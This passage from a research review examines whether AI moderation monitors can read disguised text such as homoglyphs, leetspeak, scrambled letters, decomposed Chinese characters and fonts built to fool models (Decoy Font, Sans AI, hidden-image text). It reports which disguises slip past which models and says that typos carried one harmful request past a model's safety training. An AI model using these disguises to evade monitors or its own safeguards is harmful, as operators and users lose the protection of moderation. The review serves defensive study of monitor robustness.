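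The models' internal vectors did show that the text was damaged. Lee and Lee trained a simple classifier to detect errors from these vectors, then tested it on a kind of error that was not in its training data. Given one damaged and one clean question, it scored the damaged one higher between 90 and 94 per cent of the time. When they used it to decide which questions needed reasoning, the models kept most of the improvement that reasoning gave on damaged questions and wrote 37 per cent less than if they had reasoned about every question. An operator could use the same method to pick out messages for a slower check, but only with a model whose internal vectors are accessible, which rules out most commercial services.

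None of the 2026 tests had a model both restore a damaged text and answer a question about it, so they can't show how often a wrong answer came from a failure to recover the words. A model can also answer correctly after missing half the question. Mibayashi and Ohshima replaced "currently" with "original sin", which sounds the same in Japanese, and the model still identified the right games console. The 8 per cent that ChatGPT-5.2 lost on MMLU is therefore not an estimate of 1 − M. The tests also didn't have people read the same questions, and people would probably have missed some of them too at the most severe level of damage.

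### What a model can do in six hours

Models can now read some text that no person can read at sight. AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) describes how AI lets people without specialist training break historical codes, which used to be the work of scholars and dedicated hobbyists. In one case, Carter Church, an engineer at the security company SentinelOne, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a blurry scan of a coded 1809 military briefing to Marmont, one of Napoleon's generals. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), nobody had ever fully read it. The model transcribed the marks and broke the code in about six hours.

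The briefing was in code, not disguised text, but the case shows that the difficulty of a spelling is no longer a good guide to whether a strong model can recover it. A model that can break an unknown code from a poor scan can probably read *d0ct0r*. However, newspapers report successes, and a single success can't show how often models succeed.

Six hours is also far more than any platform can spend on each post. If a monitor has a fraction of a second, the useful measure is how much it recovers in that time. An investigator with one suspicious message has no such limit and could probably recover almost anything the intended reader can.

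### The structural and capability views, for text

Language models can rebuild words from their parts when the input is text, which contradicts a strong version of the structural view. GPT-4 rebuilt sentences from letters in random order, and Wang, Gu and colleagues traced how a model assembled the meaning of a broken word from layer to layer. These results don't weaken what Zhang and colleagues found with pictures of merged symbols, because a text model receives its letters already separated.

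Every model Lee and Lee tested lost accuracy on damaged Korean text, though by different amounts. They call the weakness structural because models of different sizes and with different training all had it, but their evidence doesn't rule out that current models have all had too little training on damaged text.

The capability view fits the evidence better, provided that capability means more than size. In 2023, the strongest model recovered nearly everything a person can from scrambled English. But comparisons among small models don't support the prediction that larger models in a family will do better, and the results of two models of equal size can differ by a factor of nine. Training on text with errors and having time to write out a restored version seem to matter at least as much as size.

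Nearly all this evidence concerns scrambled words and typing errors. The 2026 tests didn't include leetspeak, and the closest they came to homoglyphs was full-width letters, so they can't show whether a text model needs information about the shapes of letters. The strongest model in those tests, ChatGPT-5.2, is also older than the one that read the briefing to Marmont.

The results are less encouraging for cheap monitors. Losses were largest and hardest to predict when a small model had to choose a label immediately. A high score on clean text doesn't rule out a large loss, since Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the best clean score and still lost 11.7 points. An operator choosing between small models would learn more by testing each one on a few hundred harmless disguised messages.

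## Whether reading the text as an image closes the gap

A monitor can use the shapes of letters if an operator converts each message to an image and gives it to a vision-language model. The model's vision encoder cuts the image into small squares called patches and turns each one into a vector. These vectors replace the ones the model would have looked up for the message's tokens.

Reading the text as an image should help most with homoglyphs, less with leetspeak and least with scrambled words. The Cyrillic *а* in *gаrden* looks like a Latin *a* in most fonts, the 4 in *g4rden* shares only some strokes with an A, and *gadren* has the right letters in the wrong order.

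### Drawing the text first

Xing and colleagues ran most of their tests of SeeTok on Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. SeeTok draws the text in a 7-pixel font and cuts the image into patches 14 pixels square, each of which holds slightly more English than a text token does. It then merges the patches in groups of four, so the model processes less than a quarter as many units as it would with text tokens.

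The researchers damaged questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, by shuffling letters, adding typing errors, or replacing 20 to 60 per cent of the letters with accented ones such as *ê* for *e*. SeeTok lost much less accuracy than the ordinary model, which read the same questions as tokens, and its advantage grew as the damage increased.

Part of that advantage may come from SeeTok's lower starting point. On clean questions it scored 52.5 per cent, compared with 61.9 for the token version. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so SeeTok started 27.5 points above chance and the token version 36.9. If damage to the text had reduced both margins by the same proportion, SeeTok would still have lost a quarter fewer points. SeeTok also had extra training on text drawn as images. Without that training, the same model scored only 32.3 per cent on pictures of the questions.

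Xing and colleagues also measured how similar a damaged sentence's vectors were to those of the original. One scrambled sentence scored 0.60 when read as tokens and 0.88 when read as an image. But "She sipped her java slowly, the rich people warmth and" scored 0.86 as an image, although the original was about savouring the aroma of coffee. A high score seems to show that two images look alike, and a sentence could get one even if its meaning is lost.

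Reading scrambled words as images hardly helped. Out of 3,200 scrambled words, the model restored 10.9 per cent from tokens and SeeTok restored 12.5 per cent from images, a difference of about 50 words. GPT-4 restored far harder scrambles from tokens alone, so a stronger text model is the better remedy for scrambling.

Arigala and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by building two versions of their speech search system that were identical except that one drew each character of the typed keyword as an image and the other used a lookup table. The table below gives the equal error rate, which is the percentage of mistakes at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. Guessing would give 50. In the hard set, the wrong keywords sound similar to the right ones.

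| Test set | Keyword | Looked-up characters | Drawn characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Plain | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Easy | Homoglyphs | 25.7 | 2.7 |
| Easy | Leetspeak | 13.1 | 9.3 |
| Hard | Plain | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Hard | Homoglyphs | 40.9 | 20.8 |
| Hard | Leetspeak | 36.0 | 31.7 |

On the easy set, drawing the letters removed about nine tenths of the errors that homoglyphs added, but only three tenths of those that leetspeak added. The input view predicts this order. However, the system is tiny and was not trained on these symbols, whereas a large language model has probably been trained on a lot of leetspeak. The experiment shows how much shape contributes when a program has no other information to use.

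### Two channels in one document

A new font called Sans AI shows how stored text can differ from visible text. It is a browser extension from the Royal Melbourne Institute of Technology (RMIT), meant to stop AI companies from collecting people's writing. According to the RMIT researchers quoted in *New 'Machine Resistant' Font Can't Be Read By AI* (Gach, 2026), it replaces every character with a random code that only that document's copy of the font can turn back into the right shape. The word *doctor* still looks the same on the page, but the file contains six codes that have no agreed meaning.

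A program can get the words by taking a screenshot, even though copying the stored text gives it nonsense. RMIT's researchers acknowledge this and say the tool is meant to stop programs that collect text in bulk without reading the page as an image.

The software developer Tom MacWright analyzed the extension's output and, in *Sans AI* (2026), calls the product "mostly marketing bluster". One of its three options, for social media, relies on two old tricks, Cyrillic homoglyphs and hidden marks that change the direction of the text, and uses no special font. The option for websites uses a special font, with codes from a range that Unicode leaves free for private use, and adds a hidden request that AI systems not read the page.

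In MacWright's sample from the website option, every lowercase *o* has the same code, so the stored text is close to a letter-for-letter cipher. A program could probably decode a long enough passage without an image of the page. The codes also reveal that the text is disguised, since ordinary English text never contains them.

The Inclusive Lens' *Sans AI reads fine to AI* (2026), a post by a blind blogger, describes trying to read a sample PDF of nine short paragraphs with VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, which speaks a document's stored text aloud. VoiceOver announced that the content was empty in two programs and said nothing in a third. The blogger then gave the file to Claude, Anthropic's model. Claude also got nothing from the stored text, so it looked at the page as an image and read all nine paragraphs in seconds.

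One clean page is an easy test, but it is the strongest case for the input view. For this document, M is about 0 for a monitor that reads the stored text and about 1 for one that reads the page as an image. H has so far assumed sighted readers, measuring the share of them who recover the words. A blind person using a screen reader relies on the stored text, as a text monitor does, and also misses the message.

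VoiceOver can also describe an image, but it produced a three-sentence summary that changed with every scan. The Inclusive Lens objects that nobody can quote, check or search such a summary, and that it is perverse to make blind people depend on AI to read a page designed to keep AI out. The post also argues that the font breaks the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the international standard that RMIT has adopted for its own content. The guidelines require that software be able to extract text and present it in another form, such as speech or braille. RMIT's page about the tool warns of problems with copying, searching and translation but does not mention screen readers.

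ShieldFont, another font that the blogger tested, could fool a monitor more thoroughly. It replaces about a quarter of the words in the stored text with plausible false ones, but displays the real words on screen. The stored text is still fluent English, with no strange codes that might arouse suspicion. On ShieldFont's demonstration page, VoiceOver read the false words aloud. ShieldFont's designers provide a way for screen-reader users to unlock the real text, though the blogger couldn't find it on that page. The designers also advise against using the font where accessibility law applies.

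### Pictures of merged symbols

Drawing the message works for Sans AI because the page contains ordinary, cleanly separated letters. Zhang and colleagues removed that separation. They took 100 four-character Chinese idioms, cut the characters in half horizontally, vertically or diagonally, and joined halves of different characters. They also split 100 eight-letter English words in two and printed the first half in red and the second in green, one on top of the other, so that *hard* overlapped *ware*.

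Ten people read everything correctly. The researchers tested nine models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Qwen2-VL-7B and two versions of LLaVA. The highest score on the idioms was 5.2 per cent, from Claude Opus 4.1, and most scores were below 2 per cent. On the English words, the highest score was 20 per cent, which GPT-5 reached with the more detailed of two prompts.

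The human result is less certain than the perfect scores make it look. Even if ten people all succeed, up to 26 per cent of the population could still fail, since ten people drawn from such a population would all succeed about one time in twenty. Native speakers who volunteer for a reading experiment are also likely to be good readers. But even if a quarter of the public couldn't read the pictures, the gap would be more than 50 percentage points.

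The English prompts are a more serious problem. Both ended with an instruction to give just the word, with "no explanation or thinking". A person who sees red and green letters on top of each other can read the red ones first and then the green ones, and a model might do something similar if it could write down each half before joining them. The detailed prompt also wrongly described the halves as "diagonally fused" and didn't mention the colours. It still raised scores, perhaps because it revealed that the answer was an eight-letter English word.

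The percentages that Zhang and colleagues report for single words are consistent with 18 attempts per word, one for each combination of model and prompt. On that count, models read *keyboard* correctly in 10 attempts and *alphabet* in 9, but never read *hardware* or several other words. Models could sometimes separate the overlapping strokes where they collided less, so the 20 per cent should be taken as a score for these prompts and models. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

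Showing models the text as an image also failed to help with ASCII art, in which the writer builds large letters out of rows of keyboard characters. Chong (2026), in *Perceptual Gaps*, tested codes written this way as a possible means of telling people from bots, giving them to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and other models both as text and as images. No model solved any code in either form, and the best identified one or two characters.

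### Two texts in the same place

Decoy Font, from the design company Mixfont, puts two letters in each position, one a thin, sharp outline and the other a soft dark shape behind it. Mixfont's *Decoy Font* traces the method to hybrid images, such as a picture that looks like Albert Einstein from nearby and Marilyn Monroe from a distance. A reader who has trouble with the shaded message can squint or move away from the screen.

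İncidelen and colleagues used this font to make DecoyBench, the set of two-layer pictures mentioned earlier. Each of its 300 images has two unrelated English phrases of the same length, about 17 characters on average. Ten people typed what they could read, with two people reading each image, and the researchers counted an answer as right only if it matched the whole phrase.

| Text and image size | People | Six models |
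|---|---|---|
| Outlined, 512 × 512 pixels | 99.7% | 80.3–99.7% |
| Shaded, 512 × 512 pixels | 96.3% | 0–1.0% |
| Outlined, 64 × 64 pixels | 0% | 0% |
| Shaded, 64 × 64 pixels | 98.7% | 93.7–100% |

The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. These were the smaller, cheaper members of their families, and all three developers have since released newer models. For the shaded text, the gap was at least 95 percentage points on the large images. On the small images, it ranged from slightly below zero to 5 points.

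The people had the advantage of unlimited time, and they could squint or lean back, which has much the same effect as shrinking the picture. They also saw their images at both sizes, and anyone who saw the small copy first would already have known the shaded phrase. İncidelen and colleagues add that they tested only ten people, one style of font and two sizes. None of this could plausibly explain a 95-point difference, but people who see such a picture unprepared may score a little below 96.3 per cent.

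With the large images, the models failed in different ways. One prompt said there were two texts and explained how to find each. Given that prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite nearly always returned two phrases, and the second was never right, even though the instructions told it not to guess. Claude Sonnet 5 nearly always returned only the outlined phrase. In a monitor, an invented phrase could cause a false positive, and a missing one lets the message through with no sign that there was more to read.

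Decoy Font also reverses the lesson of Sans AI. A person can install it and type with it, and the stored text is the real message, which anyone can copy into a plain document, while the picture misleads a model. A monitor that converts every message to an image would therefore do worse on live text in Decoy Font than one that reads the characters, so an operator who has access to both the characters and the picture has good reason to check both. If someone posts a screenshot, the operator has only the picture to check.

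### Ability, or where a model looks

The models in DecoyBench read the shaded letters once the outlines were gone, so they can recognise soft, blurry shapes. With the outlines present, either the models attend to them and miss the shading, or the vision encoder mixes the two layers so thoroughly that the rest of the model can't separate them.

Clearly instructing the models to ignore the outlines raised the best score to just 1 per cent, which suggests that attention is not the whole problem. But this evidence is weaker than it seems, because in a typical design the vision encoder processes the picture before the language model combines it with the instruction, and by then the encoder may already have favoured the sharp lines. In some cases the models read a few of the shaded letters correctly and guessed the rest, so at least part of the signal had survived encoding.

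Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When MLLMs miss what humans read*, looked for that signal inside a model. They studied text built into the broad light and dark areas of a picture, so that a house or a hillside is also the stroke of a letter. A simple classifier given the vision encoder's vectors could tell a picture with hidden text from a matching one without it 96 to 98 per cent of the time. It was much worse at identifying individual characters, scoring at most 72 for Chinese characters and 61 for Latin letters on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfection 100.

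The classifier scored 77 when the researchers gave it only the patches that contained a character's strokes. It scored 68 with random patches from the area around the text, and 65 with a set of patches that had the right shape but were in the wrong place. Knowing where to look therefore helps, but even the right patches carried only faint information about the characters. The gap seems to come partly from where a model looks, and the rest from how weakly it represents the letters.

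Tang and Shin (2026) found something similar with small print. In *Hawkeye*, they trained two Qwen models to read distant and blurred labels. Before training, the models tended to focus on the largest print in the picture. After training, more of their attention went to the fine print, and they transcribed more words in the pictures where their attention shifted most. They attended to no more areas of text than before, so the gain came from dividing their attention differently among those areas.

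### When shrinking is not enough

The repair looks easy in DecoyBench, and it looked even easier in an earlier study, *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025). *SemVink* tested 11 models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 112 generated scenes containing hidden words or objects. The models almost never found them, and telling them the answer and asking whether it was there hardly helped. Shrinking the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels let the models find 91 to 100 per cent of the hidden words.

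Shrinking helped much less in tests by Peng and colleagues. They collected 1,076 pictures, mostly profile photos, from a real platform's moderation system and had six people transcribe them. The scores below give partial credit based on edit distance from the correct text, with 100 for a perfect transcription.

| Reader | Original picture | One-eighth size | 40 × 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six people | 98.6 | not tested | not tested |
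| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 27.9 | 44.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.4 | 34.4 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.5 | 38.2 | 68.6 |

Shrinking the pictures more than doubled the scores of three models but did not improve those of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Peng and colleagues also ran newer models on the scenes that Li and colleagues had made, and none scored above 34 after shrinking. The two teams may have used different prompts, sizes or scoring rules, but a method is unreliable if its success rate falls from over 90 per cent to about a third when another team tries it. These pictures are also of a kind that had got past a reviewing model, so they can't show how often such text appears in ordinary traffic.

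Being larger did not protect models from misreading the text. Qwen3.5-9B, with 9 billion parameters, did better on the original pictures than a sister model with 235 billion, and GPT-6 Astra came last. Astra had the best score on 4 of the 12 sets of pictures that Tang and Shin used, so it is not a poor reader in general. Good results on ordinary print are therefore a poor guide to how well a model will find a hidden message.

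Training the model helped far more than shrinking the pictures. Peng and colleagues gave one copy of Qwen3.5-9B a small version of each training picture and the correct text. They then trained a second copy, which saw only the original picture, to match the first copy's predictions. After fewer than 6,000 training examples, the second copy scored 88.6 on the original moderation pictures. Its score on a test about documents fell slightly, from 95.9 to 93.0.

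This result is a problem for the structural view, because a model with no built-in knowledge of strokes or character parts learned to pick letters out of a picture through training alone. But the model was still far from reliable on Li and colleagues' scenes, where training raised its score from 1.8 to 44.6. Hidden text also differs from merged text, so someone would have to train a model on Zhang and colleagues' overlaid words to find out whether the same approach works there.

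### Choosing the size

Small print needs the opposite treatment from hidden text. On 601 questions about pictures, *Know When to Zoom* (2026) found that GPT-6.1 Sol answered 50.7 per cent correctly when given the whole picture and 83.5 per cent when the researchers split it into four. Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved from 72.4 to 82.0 per cent. Much of the text the models missed had evidently reached them too small to read.

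An operator who renders a message as an image can avoid this by making the letters large enough. Tang and Shin found that most models read clean digital text well down to a height of about 5 pixels, though some older ones needed about 7. In photographs, accuracy began to fall at about 20 pixels. When users upload pictures, the operator doesn't control the text size and can't know in advance whether to enlarge or shrink the picture. Trying several sizes takes time, and Peng and colleagues found that it can also reduce accuracy. When they gave the untrained Qwen model a small copy of each picture alongside the original, its score on questions about diagrams dropped from 86.7 to 52.4.

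Models tend to report when print is too small to read. In *Know When to Zoom*, seven models tried to read printed codes at less than half the size needed. None read any code correctly, but they mostly answered that the code was unreadable, and an operator can send such a picture to a person. The hidden messages in Peng and colleagues' pictures are more dangerous in this respect, because GPT, Gemini and Claude models answered that some of the pictures contained no text.

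### Letters made of movement

Some messages that people can read can't be captured in a single image. Mixfont's *Ghost Font* describes a video tool that draws letters as dots moving against a background of other moving dots. The letters vanish when the video stops. Each video also contains a still decoy message. Eric Lu, who made the tool, reports that Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found only the decoy until he told them exactly what technique to look for. Creative Bloq's *This optical illusion font was created to baffle AI* reports the same result for ChatGPT and Gemini. Models usually split a video into separate frames, as Popular Science explains, and no single frame of this one contains the message.

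Lu also gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro a single frame, and after 19 minutes it reported a message that didn't exist. No person could have read that frame either, so the trial is evidence that the model can invent a message, but not that people can read text it can't. The videos may show such a gap, but its size is unknown because Lu gives no reading scores for people and concedes that the text is "pretty hard for humans to read". An agent that can run code could also track the dots and recover the letters.

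Such an advantage may not last. In 2013 the designer Sang Mun released ZXX, a font that hid its letters under noise and false marks to defeat the text-recognition software of the time. When Lu gave a sample to ChatGPT 5.5 in its fastest mode, it read the words on the first attempt.

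## How disguised text changes moderation decisions

A monitor that misreads part of a post may still judge it correctly, and it can judge a post wrongly for reasons other than misreading. Testers therefore have to compare a monitor's verdicts on the same posts with and without disguise to measure how much the disguise harms moderation. Wang and colleagues designed SinoGlyphBench, their test of disguised Chinese posts, to make this comparison.

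### Matched posts in Chinese

The researchers took 980 posts from three existing collections and labelled each post *hostile*, *abusive*, *benign* or *context-dependent*. Hostile posts attack a social group, abusive posts are harmful in other ways, such as by insulting a person, benign posts are harmless, and context-dependent posts are too unclear to classify. Hostile and abusive posts count as harmful, and benign and context-dependent posts count as harmless.

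Decomposition disguises a Chinese character by writing its parts side by side, so that 加 ("add") becomes 力口. Cross-script substitution uses similar shapes from other scripts, such as the Japanese カロ for 加.

They also marked the words that decide each post's label, such as the insult in a rude question. Each post then had one version with only those words changed, one with only the other words changed, and one with both changed. All 12 models received the posts as text, and the 10 that accept pictures also received them as images. A paired evaluation compares a model's verdicts on the altered and original versions of a post, using the same prompt and format. The study contains 176,916 of these pairs, but all come from the same 980 posts, so Wang and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling whole posts.

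The evidence that people can read the posts is good for single characters and weak for everything else. The two annotators mentioned earlier recovered 99.13 per cent of the altered characters, including every cross-script form, but judging from the published percentages, only about 30 of the 572 forms they saw were cross-script. Some of the posts came from collections in which the writers had already disguised words by sound, and Wang and colleagues kept those spellings in the "original" versions. A reader of the altered version might face two disguises at once, and Mirault and colleagues found that text damaged in two ways can be much harder to read than text damaged in either way alone. H is probably high for whole posts, but nobody measured it.

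### How much the verdicts changed

| Words altered | Correct verdicts kept | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Other words only | 81.6% | 2.1 |
| Deciding words only | 77.3% | 4.4 |
| Both | 68.3% | 8.5 |
| All versions together | 75.7% | 5.0 |

Overall, false negatives rose by 6.1 percentage points and false positives by 4.7. False negatives rose by 12.5 points when both sets of words were altered and, judging from the overall figure, by an average of only about 3 points in the other two versions. False positives rose by 4 to 5 points whichever words were altered. Strange characters anywhere in a message may make models slightly more likely to flag it, while misses depend more on how much of the message is hard to read.

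On the original posts, about 50 of every 100 verdicts were correct. After the posts were altered, 12 of those 50 became wrong and 7 of the other 50 became right, so accuracy fell by only 5 points even though the models lost almost a quarter of their correct verdicts. Losing a correct verdict also doesn't always mean missing a post, because a monitor would still flag a post if the model changed its answer from *hostile* to *abusive*. The rise in false negatives is therefore more informative for an operator than the share of correct verdicts kept.

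Some false negatives are posts that a model labelled context-dependent, and an operator could send those to a human reviewer. Models used this label more on disguised text. Their accuracy on benign posts fell from 89.4 to 78.3 per cent, but only about half of that fall came from labelling the posts harmful. Nearly all the rest must have come from labelling them context-dependent, which is a reasonable response to text that a model can't read.

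When the deciding words were left intact and only the other words were altered, the models still lost 18.4 per cent of their correct verdicts. Some loss is understandable because the other words provide context. But a model may also change its verdict after an edit that doesn't change the meaning, and the study has no control for this, such as posts with a few synonyms swapped in, so it's hard to know how much of the loss comes from disguise.

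The labels are another source of doubt. On the unaltered posts, the models agreed with the labels only about half the time across all pairs. They agreed about 65 per cent of the time on a stricter set of 157 posts, which Wang and colleagues chose so that the deciding words and the rest had equal numbers of alterable characters. The two annotators who labelled every post also disagreed on some of them, with a kappa score of 0.33, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The team then reviewed and settled the disputed labels.

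Both versions of a post have the same label, so a doubtful label alone can't create a difference between them. But if people disagree about a post, a small change to it can probably change a model's verdict too. The study is therefore stronger evidence that disguising text changes verdicts than that it makes them wrong.

### Models, pictures and warnings

Altering the words hardly affected some models. The next table shows the share of correct verdicts that eight models kept on the stricter set when they read the posts as text and both sets of words were altered.

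| Model | Decomposition | Cross-script |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98.1% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.2% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.6% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.5% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0% | 66.7% |
| Intern-S2 Preview | 82.0% | 66.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.3% | 62.8% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 51.9% | 43.3% |

Each figure rests on roughly 100 posts, so differences of a few points mean little. Some differences are far larger, and model size doesn't explain them. Intern-S1-Pro has a trillion parameters but did much worse than Intern-S2 Preview, which has 35 billion. DeepSeek V4 Pro has more than five times as many parameters as V4 Flash but did only slightly better.

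For the ten models that took both text and images, showing posts as images raised the share of verdicts kept on fully altered cross-script posts from 67.0 to 74.1 per cent, but lowered it on decomposed posts from 76.5 to 70.2 per cent. This partly fits the input view. A Japanese カ in a Chinese sentence has an unfamiliar code but a familiar shape, so a picture should help. The pieces of a decomposed character are mostly ordinary Chinese characters that a text model already knows, and a picture adds the chance of misreading them.

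Wang and colleagues also tried warning the models that the text might be deliberately disguised. Averaged over the three versions, the warning raised the share of correct verdicts by only 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points. The gain was between 2 and 4 points when both sets of words were altered. On cross-script text, GPT-5.5 rose from 66.7 to 76.8 per cent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had little room to improve, lost one point. Only the two Intern models were given prompts with examples of disguised characters, and on text these worked less well than the plain warning.

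### Spelling tests in English

Researchers were testing hate-speech detectors on altered spelling before the current models existed. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 3,728 short English messages that each test one ability, such as handling one of five kinds of altered spelling. Their labels are much clearer than those of SinoGlyphBench, because they wrote the messages to be unambiguous and dropped any that their annotators disputed. Annotator agreement was 0.93 before they dropped any.

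They tested two classifiers based on BERT and two commercial services, SiftNinja and Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit. In *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection*, Das, Pandey and Mukherjee (2023) gave the same tests to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. The table shows the percentage of hateful messages each system caught.

| Alteration | Better BERT classifier | Perspective | GPT-3.5 |
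|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters | 69.9 | 88.7 | 100 |
| Missing letters | 59.3 | 74.3 | 100 |
| Missing spaces | 68.1 | 80.1 | 99.3 |
| Added spaces | 43.9 | 74.0 | 100 |
| Leetspeak | 48.0 | 68.2 | 100 |

Across the five tests combined, Perspective caught 76 per cent of the altered messages, compared with 95 per cent of the hateful messages in normal spelling. The better BERT classifier caught 57 per cent of the altered messages and 83 per cent of the normal ones. These differences only roughly measure the effect of the spelling, because the altered and normal messages are not matched pairs. SiftNinja caught more of the altered messages (13 per cent) than of the normal ones (7 per cent), though the odd spelling is unlikely to have helped it.

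Every message in the five spelling tests is hateful, so a model that flagged everything would score 100, and GPT-3.5's near-perfect scores don't show that it can recognise harmless messages. It wrongly flagged 59 per cent of normally spelled messages that quoted hate speech in order to condemn it. Das and colleagues also tested messages with emoji in place of some letters. GPT-3.5 caught all the hateful ones but wrongly flagged 48 per cent of those that criticised people for using slurs. The emoji probably didn't cause these errors, since it did no better on plainly spelled criticism. It also flagged 28 per cent of the 45 emoji messages about harmless dislikes, such as a dislike of dogs, although it had flagged no plainly spelled complaints about objects. This small comparison suggests, as the Chinese results do, that disguise can make a model more likely to flag innocent text.

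GPT-3.5 also caught 93.8 per cent of the hateful Chinese messages with decomposed characters in *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extended the tests to ten other languages. The newer models in SinoGlyphBench look worse only because that test is harder. It uses real posts, includes disputed labels and penalises models for flagging harmless text.

Altered spelling is seldom the main problem in more recent English results. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested three open models on HateCheck without special training. Mistral missed 27.0 per cent of the leetspeak messages and 25.4 per cent of plain statements of hatred, and Flan-T5 missed 22.2 and 19.9 per cent. Llama 3 missed 5.9 per cent of the leetspeak and 5.2 per cent of messages with plainly spelled slurs. But the three models wrongly flagged 77 to 94 per cent of messages that quoted hate speech to condemn it.

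HateCheck's leetspeak is mild, however, and its messages have been public for years, so newer models may have seen them in training. *Baszta* found this problem with *PL-Guard* (2025), a set of 900 Polish messages with a matched version containing typos and swapped characters. *Baszta*'s training data already contained 899 of the 900 messages, so the set couldn't serve as a test.

### Moderation services in use

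Results for services in actual use are scarcer, and the best-documented case is much less reassuring. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, the live-chat filter offered by the streaming site Twitch. They chose 50 offensive phrases that AutoMod caught in their normal spelling and had GPT-4o alter them in six ways. AutoMod caught only 4 per cent of the phrases under some of the alterations. It did much better with a few very common slurs, which it recognised in every form but one.

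That drop is the extreme, not the average, and one of the alterations reversed the phrase, which many people would struggle to read at a glance. But it is expected of a system that relies on particular words. When the researchers added slurs to 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had let through, it caught all of them. Even at a middle setting, it also blocked 89.5 per cent of harmless sentences that used sensitive words to educate or encourage.

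Disguise probably explains only a small part of what such a filter misses. Shukla and colleagues ran AutoMod at its strictest setting on unaltered messages from four existing datasets, and it caught 22 per cent of the hateful ones. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial services in 2024, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. On a set of mostly machine-written insults that avoid slurs, the services missed between about a third and three quarters of the hateful messages, so people can often get an insult past them by rewording it, without disguising the text.

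These figures will soon be out of date. Jigsaw has announced the end of Perspective (see *Bye Bye Perspective API*, 2026), and companies can change the model behind a service without telling anyone.

### Reading, recovery or judgment

According to the judgment view, a monitor can recover a message and still reach the wrong verdict. Wang and colleagues looked for such cases by sorting responses by the first step that went wrong. They then repeated the sorting with looser and stricter similarity requirements.

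| Similarity required (reading / recovery) | Reading error | Recovery error | Judgment error | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 65% | 16.7% | 9.6% | 38.9% | 34.8% |
| 85% / 70% | 24.8% | 12.0% | 32.8% | 30.4% |
| 90% / 75% | 33.8% | 14.6% | 26.5% | 25.1% |

All three kinds of error remain common at every setting, so no single repair would remove them all. The table can't show which step is weakest, because judgment errors are the most common kind at the first two settings and reading errors are at the third. The spread between the rows reflects only the three pairs of cut-offs that Wang and colleagues tried, so it isn't a margin of error.

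A reading or recovery error also doesn't always lead to a wrong verdict. About 45 per cent of all verdicts on altered posts were correct, but the middle row counts only 30.4 per cent of responses as correct. The remaining 15 per cent must have reached the right label despite such an error, and they make up about 40 per cent of the responses with these errors. In some of these cases the model presumably interpreted the post correctly but copied it inaccurately, and in others it guessed the right label.

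Some of the errors counted as judgment errors are failures to recover the text. Wang and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.5 was supposed to restore a post with decomposed characters but returned it with the characters still split. The result was similar enough to the original to pass the 70 per cent requirement, so the wrong label that followed counted as a judgment error. A restored post can also pass when it is missing the one word that determines the correct label.

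The same figures allow a rough test of the stronger form of the judgment view, which holds that disguise harms a model's judgment even after the model has recovered the words. In the middle row, models that passed the reading and recovery checks chose the right label 48 per cent of the time (30.4 out of 63.2), compared with about 50 per cent on the unaltered posts. This small gap suggests that most of the judgment errors would have happened without the disguise. However, the comparison could hide a modest effect, because the two groups contain different mixtures of posts and a model may recover the easier ones more often.

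*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) tested a probe, a small classifier that detects malicious requests to Llama 3.1 8B using the model's internal vectors instead of its answer. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of harmless requests, the probe caught 97.4 per cent of malicious ones. That fell to 85.4 per cent when the messages were altered with an average of 3.3 small slips each, such as a typo or a wrong punctuation mark. A person would hardly notice the difference, and in a wider check a language model judged that 94.6 per cent of altered messages kept their intent.

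The probe failed because it read only the vector at the end of the message, close to several of the typos. A typo greatly changes the vector at its own position, but most of the effect disappears within about ten tokens. David and colleagues added a short fixed text after each message and had the probe read the vector there. This reduced the loss from 12 percentage points to 0.6, so the model already contained the information needed for a correct verdict.

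In one reported example, heavier typos got a harmful request past Llama's own safety training, though the request's meaning was still clear. This is what we would expect if the bolder claim were true, but it is a single case in a small model.

The modest form of the judgment view has much stronger support. GPT-3.5 caught nearly all the misspelled hate speech but couldn't tell an insult from a complaint about one. In SinoGlyphBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept almost all its correct verdicts when posts were disguised, but it disagreed with the labels on about a third of posts, whether disguised or not. Better reading would change very little for a model like that, though it can still help a weaker monitor a good deal. *Baszta* regained 6.9 points of its score on disguised text just from cleaning the input.

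## What cleaning the text first can and cannot fix

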